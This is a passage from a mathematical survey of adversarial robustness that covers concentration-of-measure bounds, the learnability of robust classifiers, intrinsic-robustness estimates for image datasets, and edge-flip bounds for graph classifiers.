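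The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks of increasing width, trained to at least 99% training accuracy and then attacked with small changes to the test images. On CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off, with test accuracy staying around 50% for the fully connected networks. On MNIST, stability also rose with width in networks whose units switch between two values. On synthetic Gaussian data with a large variance, where isoperimetry is weaker, stability fell in the widest networks.

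These results fit the law but do not test its rate. By this report's count, the largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network has about 36 million weights, while mN is 154 million. The measurements are also approximate, because an attack can miss the smallest perturbation and so overstate the distance to the boundary. When every attack failed, the distance was recorded as 2, which understates it.

### Whether bit strings satisfy the assumptions

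Strictly, the hard-label law excludes bit strings, because it requires an input space in which a continuous path joins every two inputs, and its proof assumes that every point on the straight line between them is also an input. This is easy to fix. Two neighbouring bit strings with different labels are each one step from the other class, so the signed distance can have Lipschitz constant 2 instead of 1, which changes only the constants in the proof. Von Berg and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need the path condition.

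The isoperimetry assumption is a bigger problem. Scaling all strings to lie within Euclidean distance 1 of each other makes k flips a distance of √(k/N). A typical random string is about 0.4√N flips from the boundary of a majority vote. This is a distance of order N^(−1/4), far more than the N^(−1/2) that isoperimetry allows when c is constant. The assumption holds only if c grows like √N, and the law then requires about m√N parameters instead of mN.

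Measuring distance as the share of flipped bits recovers the full rate. If each flip changes a function by at most L/N, where N is the number of bits, a standard inequality for independent coordinates gives isoperimetry with c = ¼. Bubeck and Sellke remark that their proof is not tied to Euclidean distance, so the law also applies to this distance. If a model with P parameters fits m noisy labels on random bit strings, some single flip must change its score by at least order √(m/(NP)), which is 1/√N when P = m.

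The derivation requires only that the bits be independent, so it also covers random graphs with independent edges. A GNN has the same number of weights for graphs of any size, while N grows with the square of the number of nodes. If a GNN of fixed size could still fit the noise, it would therefore fall further short of mN parameters as the graphs grew.

### The cost in training data

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies what a learner can discover from random examples, however large its model. It uses the error-region definition and counts learning as feasible if the number of examples needed is at most polynomial in N.

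If the data distribution can be arbitrary, a learner can almost never guarantee robustness to even one flipped bit. Suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second, and the two bits are equal in every string that occurs. Both rules fit every example, so a learner cannot tell which is correct. Flipping one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% under one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this result to every class of rules except the trivial ones, which contain either one rule or two rules that disagree on every string.

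On uniformly random strings, a classifier's robustness depends on how many bits an attacker can flip. Monotone conjunctions, the hidden-list rules that Diochnos and colleagues studied, assign label 1 only if every listed bit is 1. If strings have N = 10,000 bits and the list has 40, a random string has label 1 with probability 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, so a million examples almost certainly all have label 0. A classifier that always answers 0 is then nearly perfect without an attack. But in 56% of strings, an attacker with 20 flips can set every listed bit to 1, which changes the true label to 1 and makes the classifier wrong.

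No learner can avoid this. Suppose the hidden list is equally likely to be either of two lists of 40 bits each, with no bits in common. A sample in which every label is 0 fits both. In at least 56% of strings, the attacker can complete one list without completing the other, and any classifier mislabels the resulting string under one of the two possible rules. Its robust error, averaged over the two rules, is therefore at least 28%.

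Learning becomes feasible when the budget grows no faster than log N. If the hidden list is short, positive examples are common enough to reveal it. If the list is long, the attacker can rarely complete it, so always answering 0 is safe. The table, calculated for this report, shows both effects for N = 10,000 and a budget of 13 flips, about log₂ N.

| Bits on the hidden list | Examples needed to expect one with label 1 | Strings whose true label the attacker can make 1 |
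|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 100% |
| 26 | 67 million | 58% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.9% |
| 60 | 10^18 | 0.0006% |

The hardest lists are about twice as long as the budget, so with a budget of k flips a learner needs roughly 4^k examples. This is N² when k = log₂ N, but it exceeds every polynomial in N when k grows faster than log N. For N = 10,000 and k = √N = 100, it is about 10^60. The limit for classifiers that err on 1% of random strings applies only at budgets of order √N, so a shortage of data can prevent robustness at much smaller budgets.

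The difficulty comes from relying on random examples. A learner that can query the label of any string needs only N queries. It starts with a string of all ones, sets one bit at a time to 0, and checks whether the label changes.

Gourdeau and colleagues' positive result also holds for non-uniform distributions over bit strings, provided that flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a fixed factor. Sparse graphs fit this condition poorly. If each pair of nodes is linked independently with probability 0.15%, Cora's overall link density, adding a link makes a graph about 675 times less likely. This factor grows without limit if density approaches zero as graphs get larger.

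Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier can be computationally infeasible. To show this, Gourdeau and colleagues start from any problem that no fast algorithm can learn, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times, and append the correct label as a final bit. Ordinary learning is then trivial because a classifier can copy the final bit, but an attacker can flip that bit. An attacker limited to k flips cannot change the majority in any block of copies, so a robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine a good one. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem.

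### Random convolutional networks

Architecture can produce adversarial examples before any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) shows this for networks with random weights. The input consists of positions, such as pixels, each with d channels, and the first layer applies the same random matrix at every location. Rotation must leave the distribution of this matrix unchanged, as it does for independent, normally distributed weights, a standard choice before training. If every activation function is odd, meaning σ(−x) = −σ(x), the later layers can have any form and any weights, provided those weights are independent of the first layer's.

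For any fixed input x and even d, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32) over the weights, either the output is exactly zero or some change of Euclidean length at most

τ·‖x‖_sp / √(d − 2)

reverses its sign. Here ‖x‖_sp is the spectral norm of the table with one column of channels per position. It never exceeds the Euclidean length of x, and it is smaller if the columns point in many different directions.

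A fully connected network is the special case with one position and d = N. For N = 150,528 and τ = 12, a change of 3.1% of the input's length, again a fraction of order 1/√N, is enough with probability at least 97.8%.

In the proof, Daniely rotates the channels at every position by the same random rotation. This doesn't change the distribution of the network, so a random network with a fixed input behaves like a fixed network with a randomly rotated input. With odd activations, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so positive and negative outputs are equally common among the rotated inputs. The isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly all rotated inputs are close to both inputs with positive outputs and inputs with negative outputs.

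Daniely also covers networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. For these networks, every layer must be random, the depth must stay fixed, and the number of channels must grow faster than the logarithm of the input size. Positive and negative outputs then each occur for at least a 1/log d fraction of the rotated inputs, with probability tending to 1. The required distance increases by a factor of order log d.

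The distance depends on the number of channels, which severely limits the theorem for colour photographs because they have only three. Even ignoring the requirement that d be even, the formula gives a positive probability only for changes more than twice as long as the image itself. The theorem is therefore not useful for convolutional networks that take raw pixels, although it may be for a network whose input already has hundreds of channels per position.

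The rotation argument also appears to extend to GNNs, which multiply every node's feature vector by the same weight matrix. The proof works with nodes in place of positions if the first-layer weights are random, the activations are odd and the features can take any real value. It covers changes to features but not to edges, because rotating the features does not change the edges.

Training removes the symmetry the proof depends on, because the learned weights favour some directions over others. Daniely's theorem therefore doesn't determine whether training preserves these adversarial examples, removes them or creates new ones. The only existence results Daniely cites for trained networks are for two-layer networks. The theorem also gives no method for finding the perturbation, although earlier work on random fully connected networks showed that a single gradient step can be enough.

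## When a robust classifier can exist, and what image data show

The concentration bounds apply to inputs that spread widely through a high-dimensional space. But a class of photographs may fill a region so small and so far from the other classes that a robust classifier exists. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) works out what such data must look like, and other researchers have measured how real image datasets compare.

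### How much space a class fills

Pal and colleagues start with volume. A class is localised at rate a if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, for a small δ, and has a volume of at most

C · e^(−aN),

where C is a constant. (They call such a class "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed the property to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.)

Their first theorem shows that localisation is necessary for robustness. It assumes that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, that none lies within ε of its surface, and that the attacker can make changes of Euclidean length up to ε. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, then at least one class is localised at rate ε. If there are K equally common classes, then every class is localised at rate ε, with Kδ in place of δ.

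The robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a robust error of at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's label, and let A⁻ be the points of A whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely in A. An input of this class withstands every attack only if it is in A⁻, so A⁻ holds at least 1 − δ of the class. Expanding A⁻ by ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on the volume of an expanded set, implies that the expansion raises the N-th root of the volume by at least ε times the N-th root of the unit ball's volume. Since A fits in the unit ball,

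vol(A⁻)^(1/N) ≤ (1 − ε) · vol(A)^(1/N).

Raising both sides to the power N gives vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)^N · vol(A), which is at most e^(−εN) · vol(A). Therefore, A⁻ is the set S in the definition, and C is the volume of A.

This condition is weaker than it sounds. The assumption that no input lies within ε of the surface confines all the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε. For N = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that smaller ball has less than one part in 10^140 of the full ball's volume. So if C is the volume of the whole ball, every class is localised at rate ε regardless of the classifier. The theorem is informative only when the region with the class's label is much smaller than the ball.

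### How far apart the classes are

Two classes can both be localised in the same tiny set, and then no classifier can tell them apart. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on distance. They call the data strongly localised if each class k has a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most a share γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of any other class's set.

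Under this condition, some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It gives label k to every point that is within ε of S_k and not within ε of another class's set. Like Yang and colleagues' nearest-class rule, it works because a change of length ε can't move an input across a gap of more than 2ε.

This proof does not use volume. The necessary and sufficient conditions do not coincide because one limits how much space a class fills, while the other limits how close the classes can be. Pal and colleagues suspect that the distance of 2ε is an artefact of their construction, and that a better one might need only ε. The matching argument for overlapping classes rules this out. If each class is a single point and the two points are 1.5ε apart, neither is within ε of the other, but an attacker can still make them identical by moving both to the midpoint.

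The same argument, which the paper does not make, shows that separation by 2ε is also necessary. If a classifier has robust error δ, it labels all but a share δ of inputs correctly under every perturbation. Among those correctly labeled inputs, any two from different classes must be more than 2ε apart. So a classifier with low robust error exists exactly when the classes are more than 2ε apart after setting aside a small share of inputs.

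Pal and colleagues think that photographs meet this condition, because a small change does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. The midpoint argument partly supports them. If people give the same answer under every change of length ε, the dogs and cats they recognise this reliably must be more than 2ε apart. But nobody has tested people on every such change, and Pal and colleagues accept that the sets of dog and cat pictures may be too complicated for a network to learn.

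### Examples that the unit-cube bound does not cover

Two low-dimensional classes constructed for this report show how far the bound can be from the robustness a classifier can achieve. Each input has 784 values between 0 and 1. In both classes the first ten values are random, so each class has only ten dimensions. The other 774 values all equal 0.4 in class A and 0.6 in class B. A classifier that checks whether the average of those 774 values exceeds 0.5 makes no mistakes, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of Euclidean length at least 2.78. This is a large change, since two random points in the cube of possible inputs are about 11.4 apart.

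The unit-cube bound gives no information about these classes because they have no volume, which makes their density infinite. Adding random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to the 774 values makes the density 10^774, and the bound then gives a probability above zero only for perturbations longer than about 23.8, close to the cube's diagonal of 28. The same classifier still withstands every perturbation shorter than 1.39.

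Pal and colleagues give an example on the surface of a sphere, with distances measured along the surface. One class clusters around a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The first class has infinite density at P, so the sphere version of the bound also fails. Their classifier cuts at a distance of 0.1, where the first class ends, so an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can get a tenth of that class misclassified.

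This report moves the cut to 0.7, and the classifier then does much better. In 100 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from P, and the robust error at a budget of 0.6 is only about 0.2%. Concentration of measure helps the classifier here because it keeps the second class away from the first.

To show that such structure is useful in practice, Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for data that lie near low-dimensional flat surfaces, one for each class. For each new image, it solves an optimisation problem that selects a few training images, then returns their most common label. They prove that this label stays the same throughout a polyhedron, a region with flat sides whose shape depends on the selected images. On MNIST the classifier is about 97% accurate. The polyhedron can contain changes much larger than those a standard certificate covers,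 but only in some directions, and finding the largest ball that fits inside it is usually too slow.

### Estimating concentration from a dataset

The general concentration theorem of 2018 does not mention volume or density. It requires only that every sizeable set grows quickly when it expands. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether this holds for image datasets. They estimate

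h(α, ε) = the smallest probability that a set can have after expanding by ε, if it starts with probability at least α.

Under the error-region definition, a classifier that errs on a share α of unperturbed inputs has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε), so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 1 − h(α, ε). This upper limit is called intrinsic robustness.

No computer can search through every possible set, so for p = ∞ budgets Mahloujifar and colleagues consider only sets that contain everything outside T boxes. Their algorithm ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, keeps those in the densest areas, sorts them into T clusters and puts a box around each cluster. The region outside the boxes is the candidate error region, which should grow slowly because few images lie near its edge. The algorithm varies the share of images in the clusters until the region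 has the required probability, then counts the test images within ε of it.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the best set of this kind approaches the true value of h as the number of boxes and the number of images grow together. The proof assumes at least T⁴ images for T boxes. The 40 boxes that worked best on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 would therefore require 2.56 million images, but the training set has 50,000, so the experiment is far from the limit in the proof.

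The expanded probability of any region the search finds is only an upper bound on h, so the true ceiling on robust accuracy can be higher than the estimate, and later work showed that it is. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single flat cut. An image falls in the error region if a weighted sum of its values is below a threshold. Shifting every value by ε changes this sum by at most ε times the total size of the weights. Their algorithm therefore looks for weights with a small total size that still give the images widely different sums.

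They tested the method on 784-dimensional normally distributed data, for which the true value of h is known. It is 84.13% for α = 50% and a shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate. The flat cut gave 84.18%, while the boxes gave no value below 100%. The table shows the resulting ceilings on robust accuracy for images.

| Dataset | Largest change to any value | Assumed error without attack | Ceiling estimated with boxes | Ceiling estimated with a flat cut |
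|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 81.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 71.2% | 92.7% |

A classifier with a 5% error rate can have a robust accuracy of at most 95%, and concentration lowers that limit by at most 1.3 percentage points at a budget of 8/255. The results are similar for changes measured by Euclidean distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues used unions of balls as error regions and found one on CIFAR-10 that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% at a budget of 0.49.

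Such slow-growing regions are unsurprising. Suppose that the red value of the top-left pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a dataset, and that a classifier errs only on the 5% of images where this value is lowest. Changes of up to 8/255 can cause new errors only on images whose value is within 8/255 above the cutoff, another 3.1% of the dataset. The adversarial risk is then 8.1%, whatever the size of the images.

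### How trained networks compare

In 2018, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was the usual point of comparison. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified 12.7% of unmodified images and 53% of images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. For a 12.7% error rate on unmodified images, the box method gave an adversarial risk of 29%. Concentration could therefore account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points.

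On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the gap seemed small, with an adversarial risk of 10.7% for the network and 8.3% for the box estimate. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was close to the limit for MNIST. The flat cut overturns that conclusion, because its adversarial risk is only 1.75% at nearly the same error rate.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from 47% for the 2018 network. That is about 20 points below the flat-cut ceiling, which might not be attainable.

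### Error regions that no one would learn

The ceiling applies to every classifier with a given error rate, including ones that no sensible training method would produce. The classifier in the red-value example, for instance, is wrong exactly when one corner of the image is dark. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that h does not depend on the labels, so reassigning all the labels in a dataset would leave the ceiling unchanged.

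An example with two bell-curve classes illustrates the objection. The true label depends on which side of the midpoint an input falls. The error region that grows most slowly lies in the far tail of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify, but a learned classifier is more likely to err near the midpoint.

This can make a considerable difference. As an example calculated for this report, suppose each class mean is 3 standard deviations from the midpoint. A classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs, all in the far tail, has an adversarial risk of 24% at a budget of 2 standard deviations. One that errs on 1% because its cut is slightly off the midpoint has a risk of 32%.

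To exclude the odd classifiers, Zhang and Evans use labels that several people gave each image. An image's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label plus the share who chose the most popular other label. It is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if the most popular other label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. For example, if an image's official label is "cat" and 70% of people call it a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a deer, its uncertainty is 0.5.

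Zhang and Evans then look for the slowest-growing set with probability at least α and average uncertainty at least γ. They use human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images to set γ to roughly the average uncertainty of the images that leading models get wrong. The resulting upper bounds on robust accuracy are much lower than those from the flat cut, so they suggest that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does.

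The new ceiling is more realistic but less general, because it applies only to classifiers whose errors fall on ambiguous images, and γ comes from existing models. A future model that made its few errors on unambiguous images could exceed it. Zhang and Evans also found that robust accuracy depends strongly on how ambiguous an image is, and they propose letting a classifier decline to answer when the label is uncertain.

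### The same images at several resolutions

All of these estimates use small images, 32 by 32 pixels or less, whereas the concentration theorems describe what happens as the number of coordinates grows. A June 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varies the resolution while keeping the content fixed. They took large photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed, 15 classes) and food (Food-30, 30 classes), along with AI-generated pictures (ResynthDB) labeled by which of ten generators made them. They shrank every image to several sizes.

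Localisation is measured by putting a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary. If the box has volume e^(−λN), where N is the number of dimensions, the class is localised at rate λ. The average side of the box is about 0.45 at λ = 0.8 and about 0.055 at λ = 2.9.

| Dataset | Average λ at 32 × 32 | At 64 × 64 | At 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
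| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

A constant λ would already mean that the volume shrinks exponentially with N. Here λ itself rises, so the volume shrinks even faster.

Some of this rise comes from the method. A box in N dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than N images, so the researchers made flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies until each class had at least 30,000. That is ten times the number of coordinates at 32 by 32 pixels but only slightly more than the 27,648 at 96 by 96. When images barely outnumber coordinates, the sample always varies very little in some directions by chance. A calculation made for this report found that this effect alone would raise λ by about 0.4 for independent noise, compared with measured rises of between 1.4 and 2.1. The true effect could be larger, because copies of the same few hundred originals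 are far from independent.

Even the lowest of these rates makes the unit-cube bound useless. At λ = 0.8, the bound gives no information until the mean squared change per value reaches about 0.25. The mean squared difference between two images of random noise is 0.17, and the attacks in the study needed changes of less than 0.001.

The researchers next trained 192 networks, using four architectures, four training or defence methods and four resolutions on each of the three datasets. They attacked each network by following its gradient in small steps until the label changed, then recorded the mean squared change that was enough to alter the label for 90% of the correctly classified images. The table shows the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The Euclidean lengths are calculated from the study's figures.

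| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | Euclidean length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000315 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.000003 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Attacks became 6 to 22 times easier per pixel as the resolution rose. On ResynthDB at the highest resolution, the typical change per pixel was about half a brightness level out of 255.

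The measured results lie between two simple cases. If a larger image contained only copies of the smaller image's pixels, the mean squared change would stay the same and the Euclidean length would grow by a factor of 6.25. If a fixed Euclidean length were always enough, as it is for classes spread evenly over the unit cube, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. Extra resolution therefore helps an attacker more than copied pixels would, but less than in the second case, which the theorems describe.

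### Why localisation does not settle the question

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that strong localisation breaks the assumptions of the concentration theorems, so geometry alone may not explain why attacks get easier. This is correct for the unit-cube bound, which attributes adversarial examples to the wide spread of each class. Attacks still succeed even though the classes are not widely spread.

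The conclusion does not extend to every concentration theorem. Points spread evenly over a sphere occupy no volume in the surrounding space, so they are as localised as possible. Yet the sphere is a standard example of a concentrated space, and the 2018 theorem applies to it in full. A class of photographs could also lie on a thin surface within which every sizeable set grows quickly. The flat-cut estimates are better evidence against this possibility because they measure growth directly, but they cover only small images.

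Localisation also does not show that robust classifiers exist, because that depends on the distance between classes. Copying each pixel of an image into a block of identical pixels reduces the volume of every class to zero, but Shafahi and colleagues proved that it leaves robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Localisation can therefore increase without limit while robustness stays the same. The researchers did not measure the distance between the class distributions, and they say that checking this condition is generally intractable for real images.

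The attacks show that 192 particular networks are vulnerable, but a robust classifier might exist that none of these training methods finds. Training may also have become less effective as the images grew. The convolutional networks all started from weights learned on ImageNet. A model with too few parameters or too little data for its input size can also be fragile even when the classes are far apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

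### Forcing a chosen label

An attacker may want a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. The study includes a theorem about such targeted attacks on the unit cube. Suppose that each label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, and that the images of a class have density at most U. Then for all but a share U·e^(−πε²) of that class, a change of Euclidean length

ε + √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to reach any chosen label.

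The proof expands the target region in the same two steps as the general concentration theorem, first by the second term and then by ε. The second term is 1.04 for V₀ = 1/30 and 1.48 for V₀ = 1/1,000, regardless of the number of coordinates. If the attacker's mean squared change per value stays fixed, ε grows with √N, so the second term becomes negligible by comparison as N grows. But when U is small, an untargeted attack needs a length of about 1, so adding 1.04 roughly doubles the required length.

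Both assumptions are doubtful for photographs. The measured localisation implies an enormous U, which makes the guarantee empty. Measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also suggest that a classifier could label every photograph in a class correctly while giving that label to a region of almost no volume. This casts doubt on their argument for the condition on V₀, which is that an accurate classifier must give every class a substantial part of the cube.

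In the experiments, targeted attacks still needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones. The table shows the ratio of the mean squared change needed for a targeted attack to that needed for an untargeted attack, again at a 90% success rate.

| Dataset | Average target, 64 × 64 | Average target, 400 × 400 | Hardest target, 64 × 64 | Hardest target, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
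| Food-30 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In Euclidean length, a targeted attack needs at most about twice as much change as an untargeted one for an average target, and about two and a half times as much for the hardest target. On VegSeed and Food-30, the ratio is lower at the highest resolution than at the lowest, as the theorem suggests. On ResynthDB, the ratio for an average target fell to 2.3 at 128 by 128 pixels and then rose. The researchers attribute this to numerical error in very small perturbations. It may also be because the most robust ResynthDB network has a different architecture at 64, 256 and 400 pixels, so the ratios do not all describe the same kind of model.

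## The counting bound applied to whole graphs

The counting bound for images carries over to graphs almost unchanged, because its proof treats an image only as a list of values. Dai and Gifford apply the bound only to images, but they prove it in their preprint's appendix for all strings of a fixed length over any alphabet. An adjacency matrix is such a string, with one bit for each of the N = n(n−1)/2 node pairs.

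Minzer, Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *On Perfectly Friendly Bisections of Random Graphs*, point out a similar bound for graphs. If a family contains a fixed share of all graphs on n nodes, nearly every graph can be turned into a member of the family by adding or removing at most some constant times n edges. They were studying ways to split a random graph's nodes into two halves so that every node has more neighbours in its own half than in the other. No published version for graph classifiers appears to exist, so the calculations below were derived for this report unless a source is cited.

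### Adjacency matrices as bit strings

For graphs on n numbered nodes, a flip adds or removes one edge. A class is interesting if it contains at most half of all graphs. As with images, for every c > 0, a fraction less than 2e^(−2c²) of the graphs in any interesting class are robust to a budget of c√N + 2 flips.

A graph with n = 100 nodes has 4,950 node pairs. Setting c = 1.5 gives a budget of 107 flips and a robust share below 2.2%. A random graph of this size has about 2,475 edges, so the budget equals 4.3% of that number. Each flip affects two nodes, so the average node, which has roughly 50 links, gains or loses about two. With 1,000 nodes the budget is 1,062 flips, which is still about two changes per node, but a typical node now has 500 links.

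Yes-or-no node features add bits to the input. If each of the 100 nodes has 50 features, the input has 9,950 bits and the budget rises to 151 changes. Giving edges several types, such as single and double bonds in a molecule, does not change the budget, because the theorem holds for any alphabet.

### Ignoring the numbering of nodes

Requiring a classifier to ignore the numbering of the nodes excludes most ways of dividing graphs into classes, but it doesn't change the bound, because the most robust classes already ignore the numbering. By Harper's theorem, Hamming balls grow the least. The ball of radius t around the empty graph contains exactly the graphs with at most t edges, and renumbering the nodes doesn't change the number of edges.

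A classifier that checks whether a graph has more than half of all possible edges ignores how the nodes are numbered. For 100 nodes, the number of edges has a standard deviation of 35, and half of the graphs above the threshold withstand about 23 edge flips. The theorem rules out any interesting class in which half the graphs withstand 60 edge flips. Both 23 and 60 grow in proportion to the square root of the number of possible edges, so the theorem also has the right rate for classifiers that ignore numbering.

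Counting each shape once, rather than counting every numbered graph, also makes little difference. Nearly all large graphs have no symmetry, so nearly every shape with n nodes corresponds to n! numbered graphs. Kiselev, Kupavskii and colleagues (2021), in *On anti-stochastic properties of unlabeled graphs*, note that the two counts agree up to a factor close to 1 and an error of order n²/2^n. For 100 nodes, this error is about 10^(−26), so the bound also holds approximately for shapes unless the class is extraordinarily small.

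A classifier that ignores numbering can still be fragile. Kiselev and colleagues constructed a property that holds for only about 2/n² of all graphs, yet one flip can give almost any graph this property. If a classifier used the property as its "positive" class, an attacker could turn nearly every negative graph positive with one flip. The construction starts from a covering code, a set of bit strings such that every string is at most one flip from a member. Because a covering code depends on the order of the bits, Kiselev and colleagues use node degrees (numbers of links) to give a large group of nodes an order that renumbering does not change. A second construction uses only the list of degrees and gives a property that holds for about 2/(n ln n) of all graphs.

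The numbering of the nodes does matter when the budget caps the number of changes at each node. For example, a classifier could label a graph by whether node 1 has links to more than half of the other nodes. In a random graph with 10,000 nodes, the degree of node 1 has a standard deviation of 50, so changing the label typically takes adding or removing dozens of links at that node. A classifier that ignores numbering can't single out node 1, but it can use the largest degree in the graph, which has a standard deviation of only about 15.

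Minzer and colleagues prove that no such classifier does much better. If a family that ignores numbering holds at least a share ε of all graphs, then all but a share ε of graphs can reach it with at most

C · ln(1/ε) · √(n/ln n)

changes at each node, where C is an unspecified constant. The largest-degree rule shows that this is the best possible rate. In the proof, every node pair has the same chance of affecting membership, because the family ignores numbering. Talagrand's inequality then implies that enough graphs outside the family have one or more flips that lead into it. The proof adds such graphs to the family in stages until its size doubles, then repeats the process. Where a graph has many suitable flips, the proof picks one that avoids nodes with many earlier changes, which keeps the number of changes at each node low.

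The best rule therefore depends on how the changes are capped. Under a cap on total edge flips, no rule that splits the graphs evenly is more robust than the edge-count rule. But a cap of one change per node still permits 50 flips in a graph of 100 nodes, which can reverse the edge-count rule's answer for about 84% of graphs.

### Why the bound fails for sparse graphs

A typical graph in the set that the theorem counts has half of all possible edges, while real networks have far fewer. A graph with average degree d has nd/2 edges, so a budget of c√N is about √2·c/d of its edges. For fixed d, this fraction does not shrink as the graph grows.

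| Graph | Edges | Budget at c = 1.5 | Budget as a share of node pairs | Budget as a share of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 100 nodes | about 2,475 | 107 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 2,810 nodes, average degree 6 | 8,430 | 2,981 | 0.08% | 35% |
| Cora, 2,708 papers | 5,429 | 2,873 | 0.08% | 53% |
| Molecule with 25 atoms and three rings | 27 | 27 | 9% | 100% |

The budget for the molecule is enough to delete every bond, so unsurprisingly some change within the budget can alter the label.

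The theorem might not rule out robustness for any of the sparse graphs in a class. About 2^87,000 graphs have 2,810 nodes and 8,430 edges, out of 2^3,946,645 graphs on 2,810 nodes. If a class also contains an appreciable share of the dense graphs, its sparse graphs are such a small fraction of it that they could all be among the 2.2% that the theorem allows to be robust.

Restricting the class to sparse graphs does not help much, for the same reason as with images close to a single photograph. If the class consists of all graphs with at most 8,430 edges, those with exactly 8,430 edges outnumber those with 8,429 by about 467 to 1, so almost every member can leave the class by gaining one edge. This does not determine whether a classifier can robustly tell one kind of sparse graph from another.

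### A bound for sparse graphs with independent edges

A better bound weights graphs by how likely they are. Suppose each node pair independently has an edge with probability q. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem for product spaces covers this distribution, but its budget grows like √N however small q is. Using the variance of each pair gives a much smaller budget.

Let A be any set of graphs with total probability of at least ½, and let D be the number of flips that a random graph needs to reach A. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of any function of independent quantities. It redraws one quantity at a time, takes the average squared change in the function, adds these averages and halves the total. Redrawing a node pair changes its status with probability 2q(1−q), and one flip changes D by at most 1. The variance of D is therefore at most

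V = ½ · N · 2q(1−q) = Nq(1−q).

D is zero for every graph in A, so it is zero with probability at least ½. Write M for the average of D. By Chebyshev's inequality, D falls M or more below its average with probability at most V/M², so V/M² is at least ½ and M is at most √(2V). A second use of Chebyshev's inequality shows that D exceeds its average by √(V/δ) or more with probability at most δ. All but a share δ of graphs are therefore within

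√(2V) + √(V/δ)

flips of A.

For 2,810 nodes and an average degree of 6, V is 8,412, and the formula gives about 420 flips, or 5% of the edges, for 90% of graphs. V is slightly less than the expected number of edges, so the budget grows roughly as the square root of the number of edges. A graph with 100 times as many nodes and the same average degree would need changes to only 0.5% of its edges.

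The node pairs can have different edge probabilities. V is then the sum of q(1−q) over all pairs, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Sharper inequalities than Chebyshev's exist for independent yes-or-no variables. *Voting Rules that are Unbiased but not Transitive-Symmetric* (2019) uses one to prove a result about random graphs. By Freedman's inequality, a standard one of this kind, D exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2V + 2t/3)). The average is at most √V, because a mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation. The table compares the budgets for 90% of graphs in the same example.

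| Method | Flips | Share of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Product-space theorem | 3,439 | 41% |
| Efron–Stein and Chebyshev | 420 | 5.0% |
| Freedman's inequality | 290 | 3.4% |
| Needed when A is the half of graphs with the fewest edges | 118 | 1.4% |

The last row shows that no method could lower the budget below 118. For 99% of graphs, Freedman's inequality gives 372 flips.

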